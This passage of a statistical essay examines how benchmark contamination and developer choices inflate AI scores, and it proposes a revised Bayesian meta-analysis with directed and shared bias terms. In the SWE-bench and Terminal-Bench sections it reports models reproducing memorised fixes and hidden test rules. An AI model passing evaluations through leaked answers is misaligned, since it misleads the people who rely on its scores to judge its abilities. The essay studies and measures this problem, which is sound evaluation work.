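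A drop doesn't prove that the test itself leaked, either. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability, a sign of having trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored reasoning steps, and that second model may have passed on information about the solutions. Developers can also overfit by choosing the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark. The cause matters less to an analyst who wants to estimate the size of the bias, since all of these problems raise the score on the old questions.

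A fresh test needs many questions because its questions differ from the original's, so the luck of which questions each test includes doesn't cancel out when their scores are compared. For a model that scores 90%, the difference between its scores on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, and GSM1k has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance alone could produce a drop of 2 points. For a model that scores 85% on GPQA Diamond, the difference from its score on a fresh set of 198 questions would have a standard error of 3.6 points, so chance could easily hide an inflation of 5 points.

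Newer studies alter existing tasks or generate new ones automatically. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. Qin and colleagues reran both versions and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Contamination could account for some of these drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. The comparison has no check on difficulty like GSM1k's human solvers or two older models, so the two effects can't be separated.

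*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests for memorization more directly by hiding an answer option and asking the model to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the option less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that the new questions are less contaminated, but a model can also guess an option from a pattern in the others. The guessing rate also can't be converted into points on the benchmark.

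### Comparing different benchmarks

Writing matched questions takes a lot of work, so some researchers compare a model's scores on a public benchmark and a private one on a similar subject. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) generate private tests from new research papers. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones, or choose what comes next. For a public score a and a private score b, the main part of their measure is 2(a − b)/(a + b), which they interpret as the degree of overestimation.

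A model that scores 80 on a public science test and 40 on the private one gets 0.67 on this measure. It would get the same value if it had never seen the public test but found reordering sentences harder than answering science questions. Some private scores also seem to reflect how the test was run. Phi-4-Reasoning got only 1% to 3% of the sentence-ordering questions right, although random guessing among four options would average about 25%. The researchers limited answers to 50 tokens (word fragments), probably too few for a reasoning model to reach an answer. On this measure, Phi-4-Reasoning's low score would still count as evidence that its public scores were inflated.

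*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead proposes testing whether scores on a benchmark shift upwards after its release, relative to scores on another benchmark. The two benchmarks don't have to be equally hard, because a constant difference in difficulty doesn't affect the shift. But developers often respond to a new benchmark by training on the skill it tests, which would produce the same shift even if no questions had leaked.

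Researchers can also compare questions within one benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web for multiple-choice questions and finds that models tend to do better on those already online. Scores tend to be lower on questions with two or more writing errors, so flaws in a benchmark can raise or lower scores. Questions that circulate online may also be easier or cover better-known facts, which could explain part of the difference. The search also misses many leaked questions, and counting some of them as clean makes the difference look smaller.

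### Auditing leaderboards and model output

An audit looks for ways answers could leak, or for signs that they did. Yang and colleagues examined nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents independently. For each, they checked three possible routes: whether solutions were available for training, whether the agent could retrieve them during the test, and whether the testing software exposed them. They could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 combinations of configuration and route. They confirmed leaks in four configurations, all through the testing software, and one of the four was historical.

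In the proposed risk-of-bias table, only the confirmed leaks would justify a rating of "high". The judgments were difficult, and before discussing their differences the two raters agreed on 90 of 117 items but on only four of nine verdicts about actual incidents.

Yang and colleagues then tested models for memory of SWE-bench Verified. They paired its tasks with similar bug fixes from the same software projects and asked models to name the files each fix changed, without showing them the code. They removed pairs in which either bug report named a file that its fix changed, leaving 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 included a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap runs from −3 to 23. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap was 7 points, with an interval from −7 to 21.

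These results are consistent with either no effect or a large one, and larger samples would not fully settle which. The comparison fixes were also public, so models may have trained on them, which would shrink the gap. The benchmark's makers selected tasks with clear descriptions, which could widen it. Even a clear gap in naming files would not show how many extra tasks a model solves because of contamination.

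Qin and colleagues looked for a more specific trace, rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced such a rule while working on nine of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. One task requires a harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions for this task, the model included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An AI judge counted the tasks, and some rules may be conventions that a model could guess from general knowledge. The count also doesn't estimate c, because the model could have learned a rule without producing it, or produce it and still fail the task.

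*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that every leaderboard publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be the most useful part for an analyst because it would estimate p directly if the cleaner tasks were as hard as the rest.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified shows why a score can be too high and too low at once. Its tasks come from real bug reports in 12 public Python projects, and the model doesn't see the tests that check its code. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems to select 500 fair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

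OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the human fix and 15 turns to draw out details. One AI judge rated the answers, another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and researchers then reviewed the strong examples they published. Each of the three models could reproduce a fix or exact details of a problem for some tasks. Gemini gave the exact change for one task when it was shown only the task's ID number.

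The published audit doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could do this for, so it gives no value for c. It also doesn't compare the models' scores on remembered tasks with their scores on equally hard tasks they hadn't seen. It shows that contamination reached models from three developers, but not how many points it added.

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description omitted. The remaining seven had other problems. The 59.4%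 applies only to these 138 difficult tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but the tasks that OpenAI did not audit may contain more flaws.

These flaws lower scores, but less for a model that remembers the original fix. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't an explicit requirement in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the correct detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. The model solved this task and 30 others that were nearly impossible.

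Contamination can raise a score more when some of the tests are faulty. Suppose a model can solve 90% of sound tasks, but 16% of all tasks have tests that nobody could pass without knowing the original fix. Its clean score is 0.84 × 90, or 75.6%. If a fifth of the tasks leak and the model solves 95% of those, its score rises to 79.5%. Contamination has added 3.9 points, compared with 1 point if all the tests had been sound, because memory helps most on tasks that are otherwise impossible. The score is still about 10 points below the model's 90% success rate on sound tasks.

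Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, which means it failed 25 tasks. It therefore passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed. It may have remembered some of the fixes or guessed the missing requirements from conventions in the surrounding code, but we can't tell which from the score.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 286 broken, and engineers judged 249 of them broken.

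Many of the flaws were familiar, such as tests that reject correct solutions, but some tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose overly lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Broken tasks on SWE-bench Pro can therefore raise or lower a score, and we can't tell from the 30% figure alone whether scores are too high or too low overall.

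A model with no contamination should score lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, because Pro is meant to have longer and more realistic tasks. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure contamination, even if Pro itself is uncontaminated. Suppose the model from the worked example solves 75% of the sound tasks on Pro, and 25% of Pro's tasks are impossible. Its clean score is 56.3% on Pro and 75.6% on Verified, a gap of 19 points without any contamination. Some contamination of Pro would raise the model's Pro score and narrow the gap, even though it would make the results less reliable.

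The gap between Verified and Pro scores has also changed too fast to measure what models have memorised. The best models' score on Pro rose 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. Scores on Verified had already reached about 75% by August 2025, so they could rise by at most another 25 points. The gap must therefore have narrowed by more than 30 points, but there is no reason to think that newer models have memorised fewer of the fixes in Verified.

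## Does the published model correct scores that are all inflated?

The model published by Raices Cruz and colleagues does not correct scores that are all inflated. It can move the pooled score towards the reports that an analyst trusts most, but not below the lowest reported score. If contamination or favourable setups have raised every score, the true value lies below all of them, and no combination of low, unclear and high ratings will bring the pooled score down to it.

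### Why the pooled score stays among the reports

A rating affects the result only through study quality, q, and q affects the pooled score only through the weights. Suppose the errors in the scores follow normal distributions and the analyst puts a flat prior on μ, which treats every value as equally plausible before seeing the data. For a given τ, the posterior mean of μ is then

(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ), with wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²/qᵢ)

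where yᵢ is a reported score and sᵢ is its standard error. Every weight is positive, so the result must lie between the lowest and highest scores. To bring it all the way down to the lowest score, the analyst would have to give every other report a weight of zero, and the method's lower limit of 0.1 for q prevents that.

In a full analysis τ is unknown, but this doesn't change the argument. *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* (Röver and Friede, 2020) shows that averaging over the plausible values of τ produces another weighted average, in which each report's weight is the average of its weights at the different values. The paper uses an ordinary random-effects model, but the same step applies here because q only changes the formula for the weights.

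The published model differs slightly from this simplified version. Its prior on μ is a nearly flat normal distribution on the log-odds scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. This prior acts like an extra report of 50% with almost no weight, and would lower the pooled score in the example below by about 0.01 points. The model also uses counts of successes, so the weighted average is an approximation, but a close one when a test has hundreds of questions and scores are well below 100.

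### Three inflated reports

Suppose a model's clean accuracy on a benchmark is 70%, and three organisations publish scores for it. The developer reports 80%, a partner company reports 78%, and an independent laboratory reports 72%. An analyst rates the developer's report high-risk, the partner's unclear and the laboratory's low-risk. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, and τ is fixed at 2 to keep the arithmetic simple, so each weight is 1/(4 + 4/q).

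The pooled score is lowest when the laboratory's quality, q, is as high as the rules allow (0.95) and the other two qualities are as low as possible (0.1). The laboratory's weight is then 1/(4 + 4.21), or 0.122, and each of the others has a weight of 1/(4 + 40), or 0.023. The weighted average is 73.9. The pooled score is highest when all three qualities are 0.5, the one value that the low and high ranges share. The weights are then equal, so the pooled score is the plain mean.

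| Ratings (developer, partner, laboratory) | Lowest pooled score | Highest pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| High, unclear, low | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| All unclear | 73.9 | 78.6 |
| All high | 76.7 | 76.7 |

None of these ranges contains 70. At the lower bound, the mixed ratings remove 2.8 of the 6.7 points of inflation in the plain mean, but only because the laboratory's score was less inflated than the others. The analyst also can't report 73.9 as the corrected score, because the method gives no reason to prefer it to 76.7.

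Rating every report unclear raises the upper bound to 78.6, because the set of priors then includes some under which the developer's report is the best of the three. Raices Cruz and colleagues recommend this analysis as a quick check. The expected score is above 73 for every combination of qualities, so a claim that the AI model scores above 73 would pass the check and still be wrong.

If the analyst rates all three reports high-risk, the mean doesn't move, because high-risk reports share one q and so keep equal weights. Only the uncertainty grows, with the posterior standard deviation rising from 1.6 points without bias to 3.8 at q = 0.1. The 95% interval then runs from 69.2 to 84.2. It includes the true value of 70, but it also extends more than 4 points above the developer's own score, although the analyst worried that the scores were too high.

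An informative prior on μ could lower the result further. If the analyst expected a score of 70 with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lower bound would fall from 73.9 to 73.1. A standard deviation of 2 would lower it to 71.5, below every reported score, but an analyst with that much certainty would have little need for the reports. A prior based on the developer's previous model might also carry over the inflation in that model's score.

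### When there is only one report

The pooled score is a weighted average, so if the developer's score of 80 is the only report, the pooled score is 80 whatever the report's rating. The lower and upper bounds on the mean are also both 80, which an analyst could mistake for a very robust result. This is common, since most published scores have no second source.

The rating does change the spread. The posterior variance is s² + τ²/q, so with τ = 2 the standard deviation is 2.9 points at q = 0.95 and 6.6 points at q = 0.1. Lowering q from 0.95 to 0.1 reduces the probability that the true score is above 75 from 96% to 77%, as it should when the analyst trusts the report less. But it also raises the probability that the true score is above 85 from 4% to 23%. An official checking whether the model had crossed a threshold of 85 would become more concerned after learning that the developer had probably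 exaggerated. The analyst also can't estimate τ from one report, so all of these figures depend on the value assumed.

A different bias model can correct a single study. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* applies one to a Swedish study of anti-D immunoglobulin, an injection that stops pregnant Rhesus-negative women from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. The study compared treated women with women from an earlier period, and neither the patients nor their carers were blinded. Four assessors judged the likely size and direction of each bias, and all expected the total bias to favour the treatment.

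Adjusting for these biases moved the odds ratio from 0.24 to 0.39, closer to 1, which would mean no effect. The upper end of its 95% interval rose from 1.10 to 3.04. If the assessors had centred every bias on zero, the estimate would have stayed at 0.24 and only the interval would have widened.

### When the reports agree

Because q is defined relative to τ, the bias the model allows shrinks to zero as τ does. The next table repeats the three-report example, with its original mixed ratings, for different values of τ. The upper bound is 76.7 in every case.

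| τ (points) | Standard deviation of bias at q = 0.1 | Lowest pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 76.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 74.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 73.9 |
| 5 | 15 | 73.3 |

When τ is zero, the ratings have no effect. Increasing τ gives them more influence, but the lower bound never falls below 73.2, however large τ becomes, because the laboratory's q can be at most 9.5 times as large as the others'.

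Contamination can produce the small values of τ at which the ratings have little or no effect. Suppose leaked answers raise a model's score from 70 to 75, and three laboratories with nearly identical setups report 76, 75 and 74. With standard errors of 2 points, chance alone would usually produce more scatter than this, so the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ is zero. The pooled score is 75, with a 95% interval from 72.7 to 77.3. Rating all three reports high-risk would not change this result, even if the analyst had strong evidence of contamination.

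A Bayesian analysis would spread τ over a range of small values rather than fix it at exactly zero, which would allow for a little bias. The amount of bias allowed would depend mostly on the analyst's prior on τ, which the published method does not vary and which is unrelated to the evidence of contamination.

Röver and Friede's formulas show why the data can't reveal that all the scores are inflated. With two studies, the inference about heterogeneity (τ) depends only on the absolute difference between their results, so reports of 75 and 76 lead to the same inference as reports of 70 and 71. In their example, a small study's own result has a weight of 29% in the estimate of its true effect when it coincides with a large study's result, and 63% when the two are far apart. Relying more on the large study when the results agree makes sense if agreement means that both are right, but two contaminated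 scores can agree just as closely.

The same reasoning covers any bias that all reports share. If every score rises by b points, the differences between scores stay the same, so the model's conclusions about τ and all of its weights stay the same too. The weights, divided by their total, add up to 1. The new pooled score is therefore

(weighted average of the original scores) + b

and the whole of b passes into the result. In the three-report example, suppose that contamination accounts for 2 points of every score, and the developer's and partner's choices account for the rest of the inflation. Without contamination, the reports would have been 78, 76 and 70, and the bounds would have been 71.9 and 74.7 instead of 73.9 and 76.7. Both ranges are 2.8 points wide, so an analyst who saw only the second would have no sign of the shared error.

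More reports make the problem worse because they narrow the interval around the wrong value. If nine more laboratories reported scores that averaged 75 and showed as little scatter, the interval for the contaminated model would shrink to 73.9–76.1, with sampling errors still treated as independent.

The published model has no term for a shared bias. Adding one with a mean of zero would widen the interval and keep it from shrinking indefinitely as more reports are added, but the pooled score would stay at 75. To lower the score, the analyst has to give the term a prior that makes upward bias more likely than downward bias.

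### The dispute over quality scores

Statisticians debated a similar problem long before the 2022 paper. Many meta-analysts used to weight each study by a quality score. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland objected to this in a 1994 comment, "Quality scores are useless and potentially misleading", and developed the argument with Keith O'Rourke in 2001.

Pescott and Stewart (2022), in *Simulation-based study design accuracy weights are not generalisable*, restate the case against a proposal to weight ecological studies by design type. A single score combines many features of a study and is very unlikely to be proportional to the study's actual bias. Weighting by the score may reduce bias but often increases variance, so the overall error may not improve. Weights also can't adjust for the direction of a bias.

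The first of these objections is weaker against the 2022 method, which compares studies without adding up their ratings and uses a range of weights instead of a single one. The objection about direction still applies fully.

Greenland and O'Rourke preferred regression, in which the analyst records separate features of each study, estimates how the results change with them, and predicts what a study without flaws would find. The statistician Donald Rubin had proposed this kind of extrapolation to an ideal study around 1990. Zhang, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2023), including Rubin, offer a practical version called response-surface meta-analysis.

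A regression can give an estimate below every reported score, which a weighted average with positive weights cannot do. Suppose the laboratory's report in the example has one known problem, the partner's has two and the developer's has three. A straight line fitted to their scores of 72, 78 and 80 rises by 4 points per problem and predicts 68.7 for a report with none. That is close to the true value of 70, but partly by luck. The prediction has a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the plain mean, and three reports are barely enough to fit a straight line.

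The regression also cannot correct a bias that all the reports share, unless the analyst adds an assumption. If the laboratory's one problem is contamination, all three reports have it, and comparing them cannot show how much it raised the scores. The prediction of 68.7 assumes that removing contamination would lower the score by the same 4 points as removing any other problem. An analyst would need results from fresh questions or from other models to check this.

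Doi, Barendregt and colleagues (2015) defend weighting in *Advances in the meta-analysis of heterogeneous clinical trials II*. They say that correcting for the size of each bias is impractical because a flaw in a study has no definite relationship to the size or direction of the resulting error, and they cite Greenland and O'Rourke themselves on this point. The two sides agree that a quality score is a poor measure of bias, but disagree about how to account for bias. In an earlier article, Doi notes that critics had judged the scores by how well they tracked the size and direction of bias. Doi and colleagues use the scores only to decide how much variance to attribute to bias.

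Their model treats quality as a ratio of variances, much like q. It then divides each study's quality by the highest in the meta-analysis, so the best study always gets a 1, however bad it is. Three equally poor reports would therefore get the same weights as three equally good ones, as they do under the 2022 method.

Doi and colleagues tested the model on about a million simulated meta-analyses. Its average squared error was lower than that of the ordinary random-effects method when the trials differed, and no higher even when the researchers assigned the quality scores at random. But the biases in the simulated trials seem to have balanced out around the true effect. When the researchers used the true variances to set the weights, the average error was zero, which could not happen if most of the trials had erred in the same direction. The results therefore support weighting when biases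 balance, but don't show how well it works when they don't.

Their medical example shows how weighting can help. Nineteen trials had tested magnesium as a treatment for heart attacks, and one very large trial conflicted with the pooled result. The random-effects method gave the trials nearly equal weights and found an odds ratio for early death of 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.89. The quality-weighted model, which gave more weight to larger and better trials, found 0.81, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.08, and so no clear benefit. This weighting could move the estimate towards large, good trials, but a benchmark analyst may have no good report to favour if every evaluator used the same leaked questions.

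*Adjusting meta-analyses for study quality* (Mao, 2026) argues that weighting by quality is unavoidable, because an analysis without explicit quality weights implicitly treats all studies as equally good. In Mao's simulations, quality weights reduced bias and improved the coverage of confidence intervals when the quality scale's reliability, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between studies, was above 0.5. Nobody has measured this reliability for benchmark reports. The Alberta tool's kappa of 0.70 doesn't show that it is above 0.5, because two raters can agree on a rating that has little to do with bias.

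Researchers also disagree about whether to restrict an analysis to the better studies. In *Stratification by quality-induced selection bias in a meta-analysis of clinical trials*, Stone, Gurunathan and colleagues reanalysed one meta-analysis with 25 quality scales and concluded that grouping studies by quality introduces bias. Studies tend to have lower quality if they are imprecise or have large effects, so effect size and precision become linked within a quality group even if they were not linked before. Mao finds that restricting an analysis to better studies can give more consistent results under a random-effects model. The choice matters less for inflated benchmark scores, because restricting the analysis still leaves the mean too high. In the example, dropping the developer's report gives a mean of 75, and keeping only the laboratory's gives 72.

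Weighting is easiest to defend when the analyst knows that a study is flawed but not which way the flaw pushed the result. For developers' scores, the direction of the bias is often better known than its size. Developers' scores tended to be higher than independent scores in Donahue's matched pairs, and contamination normally raises scores. The size of the bias in any one report remains uncertain, as Doi and colleagues say of trials, but an analyst who sets the mean bias to zero discards information about its direction.

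### Where the published model fits

Raices Cruz and colleagues state the zero-mean assumption right after the model's equations. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, one of their sources for the idea of study quality, combines quality weights with a shift in each study's result to account for the expected bias. The 2022 model keeps the weights but sets the shift to zero, so the obvious fix is to restore the shift.

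Raices Cruz and colleagues advise a more detailed analysis when this coarse first step makes a large difference, which is sensible for trials whose biases could go either way. But with only one report, or several equally doubtful ones, the adjustment makes no difference to the mean, so an analyst following this advice might skip the detailed analysis when it is most needed.

For some benchmark reports, though, the assumption is reasonable. Suppose three independent laboratories test a model on private questions and none fully describes its setup. One may have used a prompt that suited the model, while another may have set a tight token budget or lost answers to hosting failures. The analyst knows that such differences can raise or lower a score, but doesn't know which ones affected which report. If the true value is 70 and the laboratories report 73, 69 and 68, rating them all unclear gives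 bounds of 68.8 and 71.8, with the same standard errors and τ as before. The bounds contain the true value, and their width shows how much the missing details matter.

The statistical model fits even better when each laboratory also runs a second AI model under the same setup and the analyst pools the differences between the two scores. If a laboratory has no stake in either AI model, its choice of prompt is as likely to favour one as the other, which is close to the original assumption about treatment and control groups. This assumption fails if only one of the AI models was trained on the benchmark questions.

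*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* uses expert judgments in which a range centred on no effect means that the bias is equally likely to favour either side. Before looking at the score in each benchmark report, an analyst can similarly ask whether a score 5 points too high would be less surprising than one 5 points too low. If it would, the published model is wrong for that report.

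## How can the method be changed to allow bias in one direction?

Two changes let the method handle bias that mostly pushes scores up. First, each rating sets a range for the average size of a report's bias. Second, a new term represents the bias that all reports on the same model and benchmark share. The pooled score can then fall below every reported score. The bounds also get wider, and some of that width remains no matter how many reports the analyst collects.

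### The revised model

The revised model is an original construction from published parts, and nobody has tested it on real benchmark data. It splits each reported score into five parts:

report = μ + θ + b + c + error

As before, μ is the score the analyst wants to know, θ is the real effect of the evaluation setup, and the error is due to chance. The report's own bias is b, which might come from publishing the best of several runs. The shared bias is c, which mostly comes from contamination. (The leakage formula used the letter c for the share of leaked questions, which is a different quantity.)

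The published model gives each report a bias term with a mean of zero. *Use of a random effects meta-analysis in the design and analysis* points out that methodological flaws often cause errors whose expected value is not zero, which makes the random-effects mean a biased estimate of the target. In the revised model, the mean of b can be anywhere in an interval that depends on the report's rating. The example below uses illustrative intervals of 0 to 1 point for low risk, 0 to 10 for unclear risk and 2 to 10 for high risk, with 0 to 5 for c.

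The intervals need not start at zero. If a rival ran the test, the bias might lie between −10 and −2. For an independent laboratory that sometimes loses answers to hosting failures, the interval might be −3 to 1.

For given values of the biases, the pooled score is

weighted average of (report − mean of b) − c

and the bounds are its smallest and largest values over all the intervals.

### The three reports again

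In the earlier example, a model's clean accuracy was 70%, and a developer, a partner company and a laboratory reported 80%, 78% and 72%. The published method gave bounds of 73.9% and 76.7%. The next table uses the new intervals, with equal weights to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Report | Score | Rating | Mean of b | Score minus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 80 | High | 2 to 10 | 70 to 78 |
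| Partner | 78 | Unclear | 0 to 10 | 68 to 78 |
| Laboratory | 72 | Low | 0 to 1 | 71 to 72 |
| Average | 76.7 | | 0.7 to 7.0 | 69.7 to 76.0 |

Without shared bias, the bounds are 69.7 and 76.0. Subtracting a c between 0 and 5 points reduces only the lower bound, to 64.7. Both ranges contain the true value of 70.

The first range contains the true value partly by luck. Contamination added 2 points to every score in the example, and the intervals for the developer and the partner were wide enough to include an error of that size. The laboratory's report alone would give a range of 71 to 72 without c, which misses the true value, and 66 to 72 with c.

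The revised model also works when only the developer has published a score. If that score is 80, the published method leaves it at 80 whatever its rating. The revised model gives bounds of 70 to 78, or 65 to 78 with shared bias.

Using equal weights makes little difference here. If study quality, q, also varies as in the published method, the lower bound before subtracting c falls from 69.7 to 69.5 and the upper bound stays at 76.0. The shift brings the three scores closer together, so their weights matter less.

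Adding doubtful reports to a good one can widen the bounds. The laboratory's report alone gives bounds of 66 to 72, much narrower than the bounds from all three reports. But a single report has a larger standard error, 2.8 points instead of 1.6, once differences between setups are included. Extending the bounds by 1.96 standard errors on each side gives 60.5 to 77.5 for the laboratory alone and 61.5 to 79.2 for all three, so the two doubtful reports add about as much uncertainty about bias as they remove in chance error.

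### What more reports can't narrow

Suppose only low-risk laboratories publish scores, each with a standard error of 2 points and a τ of 2. The next table shows how the width of the extended range changes as the number of laboratories grows, assuming their sampling errors are independent.

| Laboratory reports | Width from chance and setups | Width from b | Width from c | Total width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
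| 1 | 11.1 | 1 | 5 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 1 | 5 | 12.4 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 1 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |

Chance error shrinks towards zero, but the 5 points from c never change. The width from b doesn't shrink either, because every laboratory could be a full point too high on average. An analyst can reduce the width from b by finding reports with narrower intervals, but no choice of evaluator reduces c.

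Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data would narrow it only to a range. Here, a true score of 75 with no shared bias and a true score of 70 with 5 points of shared bias predict the same reports, so the reports alone cannot distinguish them. If the prior on μ is flat, the posterior distribution of c is therefore identical to its prior, however many reports the analyst has.

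The reports do carry some information about differences in b. The developer's score is 8 points above the laboratory's, with a standard error of 4 points on the difference, so the developer's bias probably exceeds the laboratory's by between 0 and 16 points. The intervals in the example already limit this difference to between 1 and 10 points, so three reports add almost nothing. Dozens of reports from each kind of evaluator could narrow that range.

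*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a similar result for language models that label text. An economist might ask several models to label comments as toxic or harmless, in order to estimate the share that are toxic. The models may make the same mistakes because they share training data, so the paper allows any dependence between their errors. With no other information, the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%, however many models and prompts the economist uses. The models might, for example, produce the same pattern of answers for toxic comments as for harmless ones.

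Outside checks make the problem solvable. Suppose the models flag 60% of comments as toxic, and a separate study shows that they flag at least 90% of toxic comments and at most 10% of harmless ones. The bounds in the paper then put the true share of toxic comments between 55.6% and 66.7%. This result is about labels rather than benchmark scores, but in both cases information about a shared error has to come from a measurement that does not share it.

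### Scores close to 100%

Subtracting points works for scores in the 70s but can fail near the ends of the scale. If a rival reports 98% and its bias could be −5 points, the corrected score could be 103%. The published model avoids this by working with log-odds, and the revised model can do the same. Correcting for a bias of 0.5 in log-odds lowers a reported score of 70% by about 11 points, to 58.6%, and a reported score of 95% by 3 points.

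Log-odds don't solve the problem for contamination, which adds less to a strong model's score on either scale. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, assessors decide whether each bias is additive, meaning it doesn't depend on the size of the treatment's effect, or proportional to that effect. Giving the wrong dose in a trial, for instance, changes the result more if the drug works well. Contamination resembles a proportional bias, since it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the model's clean accuracy and its success rate on leaked questions.

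The interval for c should therefore depend on the score. Suppose that at most a fifth of the questions leaked and that the model gets 95% of those right. By the leakage formula, c can then be as large as 5 points for a reported score of 75%, but only about 1.3 points for a score of 90%.

### Earlier models of directed bias

The published model's idea of study quality goes back to Spiegelhalter and Best (2003), *Bayesian approaches to multiple sources of evidence and uncertainty*. They compared two artificial hips, the Stanmore and the Charnley, by how often patients needed a second operation. A Swedish registry and a series of cases from one hospital favoured the Stanmore, with hazard ratios (relative rates of reoperation) of 0.55 and 0.44. A small randomised trial leaned towards the Charnley, with a ratio of 1.34. With every study's quality, q, set to 1, the pooled ratio was 0.54. Lowering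 q to 0.1 for the registry and 0.05 for the case series raised it to 0.82.

That adjustment used only weights, so it could not have moved the ratio beyond the trial's 1.34. Spiegelhalter and Best noted that the mean of a bias need not be zero if the analyst suspects it runs in one direction, but they kept it at zero in the example. They also judged that three studies were too few to estimate τ accurately, so they used an informative prior for it. An analyst with three benchmark reports would probably have to do the same.

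*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes an analysis of passive smoking and cancer in which Wolpert and Mengersen corrected each study's result for people misclassified as smokers or non-smokers. They used reports on how often studies make this mistake to estimate the size and direction of the resulting bias, then subtracted it.

When there is no such evidence, experts can estimate the bias. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, assessors first judge separately how severely each flaw could favour the treatment and the control. They then mark a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true bias as not. The analyst treats this range as the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. If an assessor marked 2 to 10 points for a developer's report, the analyst would give its bias a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.

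The paper applied this procedure to eight studies of anti-D immunoglobulin. Before adjustment, the pooled odds ratio was 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. After adjustment for all the biases, it was 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The estimate changed little, but its variance almost tripled. For each study, the assessment took an hour plus at least an hour of preparation, and one person spent at least three more hours on a checklist.

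That paper's model has no term like c. According to its discussion, biases are probably positively correlated across trials, and the adjusted results deserve even less weight than they get in the model. Leaving out that correlation would be a more serious mistake for benchmark reports, because the evaluators use the same questions.

*Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors* (Welton, Ades and colleagues, 2009) estimates the bias from collections of past meta-analyses instead of asking experts. Its model allows bias to vary between trials in one meta-analysis and between meta-analyses, and treats the overall mean bias as uncertain. The variation between trials averages out as trials accumulate, but the other two kinds of uncertainty do not, so high-risk trials can provide only limited information, however many there are. The revised model has the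 same limit because of c. For example, if c has a prior standard deviation of 1.4 points and μ has a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of μ can never fall below 1.4 points.

*Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* estimates a separate distribution of bias from past trials for each combination of risk-of-bias ratings, then adds expert opinion about the particular trial. One way to do this is to combine the distribution statistically with one based on the experts' opinions. Another is to show experts the distribution from past trials and ask which part fits the trial they are judging. The second approach would suit benchmarks, since matched pairs could supply the distribution and the ratings could guide the choice of which part to use.

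Ratings may be a fairly weak guide, though. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* reports a study in which assessors compared pairs of trials that a statistical model had estimated to be the most and least biased in their meta-analyses. The assessors judged the two trials equally biased in 68% of pairs. When they chose one as more biased, their choice matched the model's estimate 79% of the time for blinding and for concealment of treatment assignment, but only 56% of the time for missing data. Guessing would match about 50% of the time. This is a reason to let the intervals for different ratings overlap. In the example, the interval for unclear ratings overlaps the other two, but the intervals for low and high ratings don't overlap each other, so the example may rely too much on the ratings.

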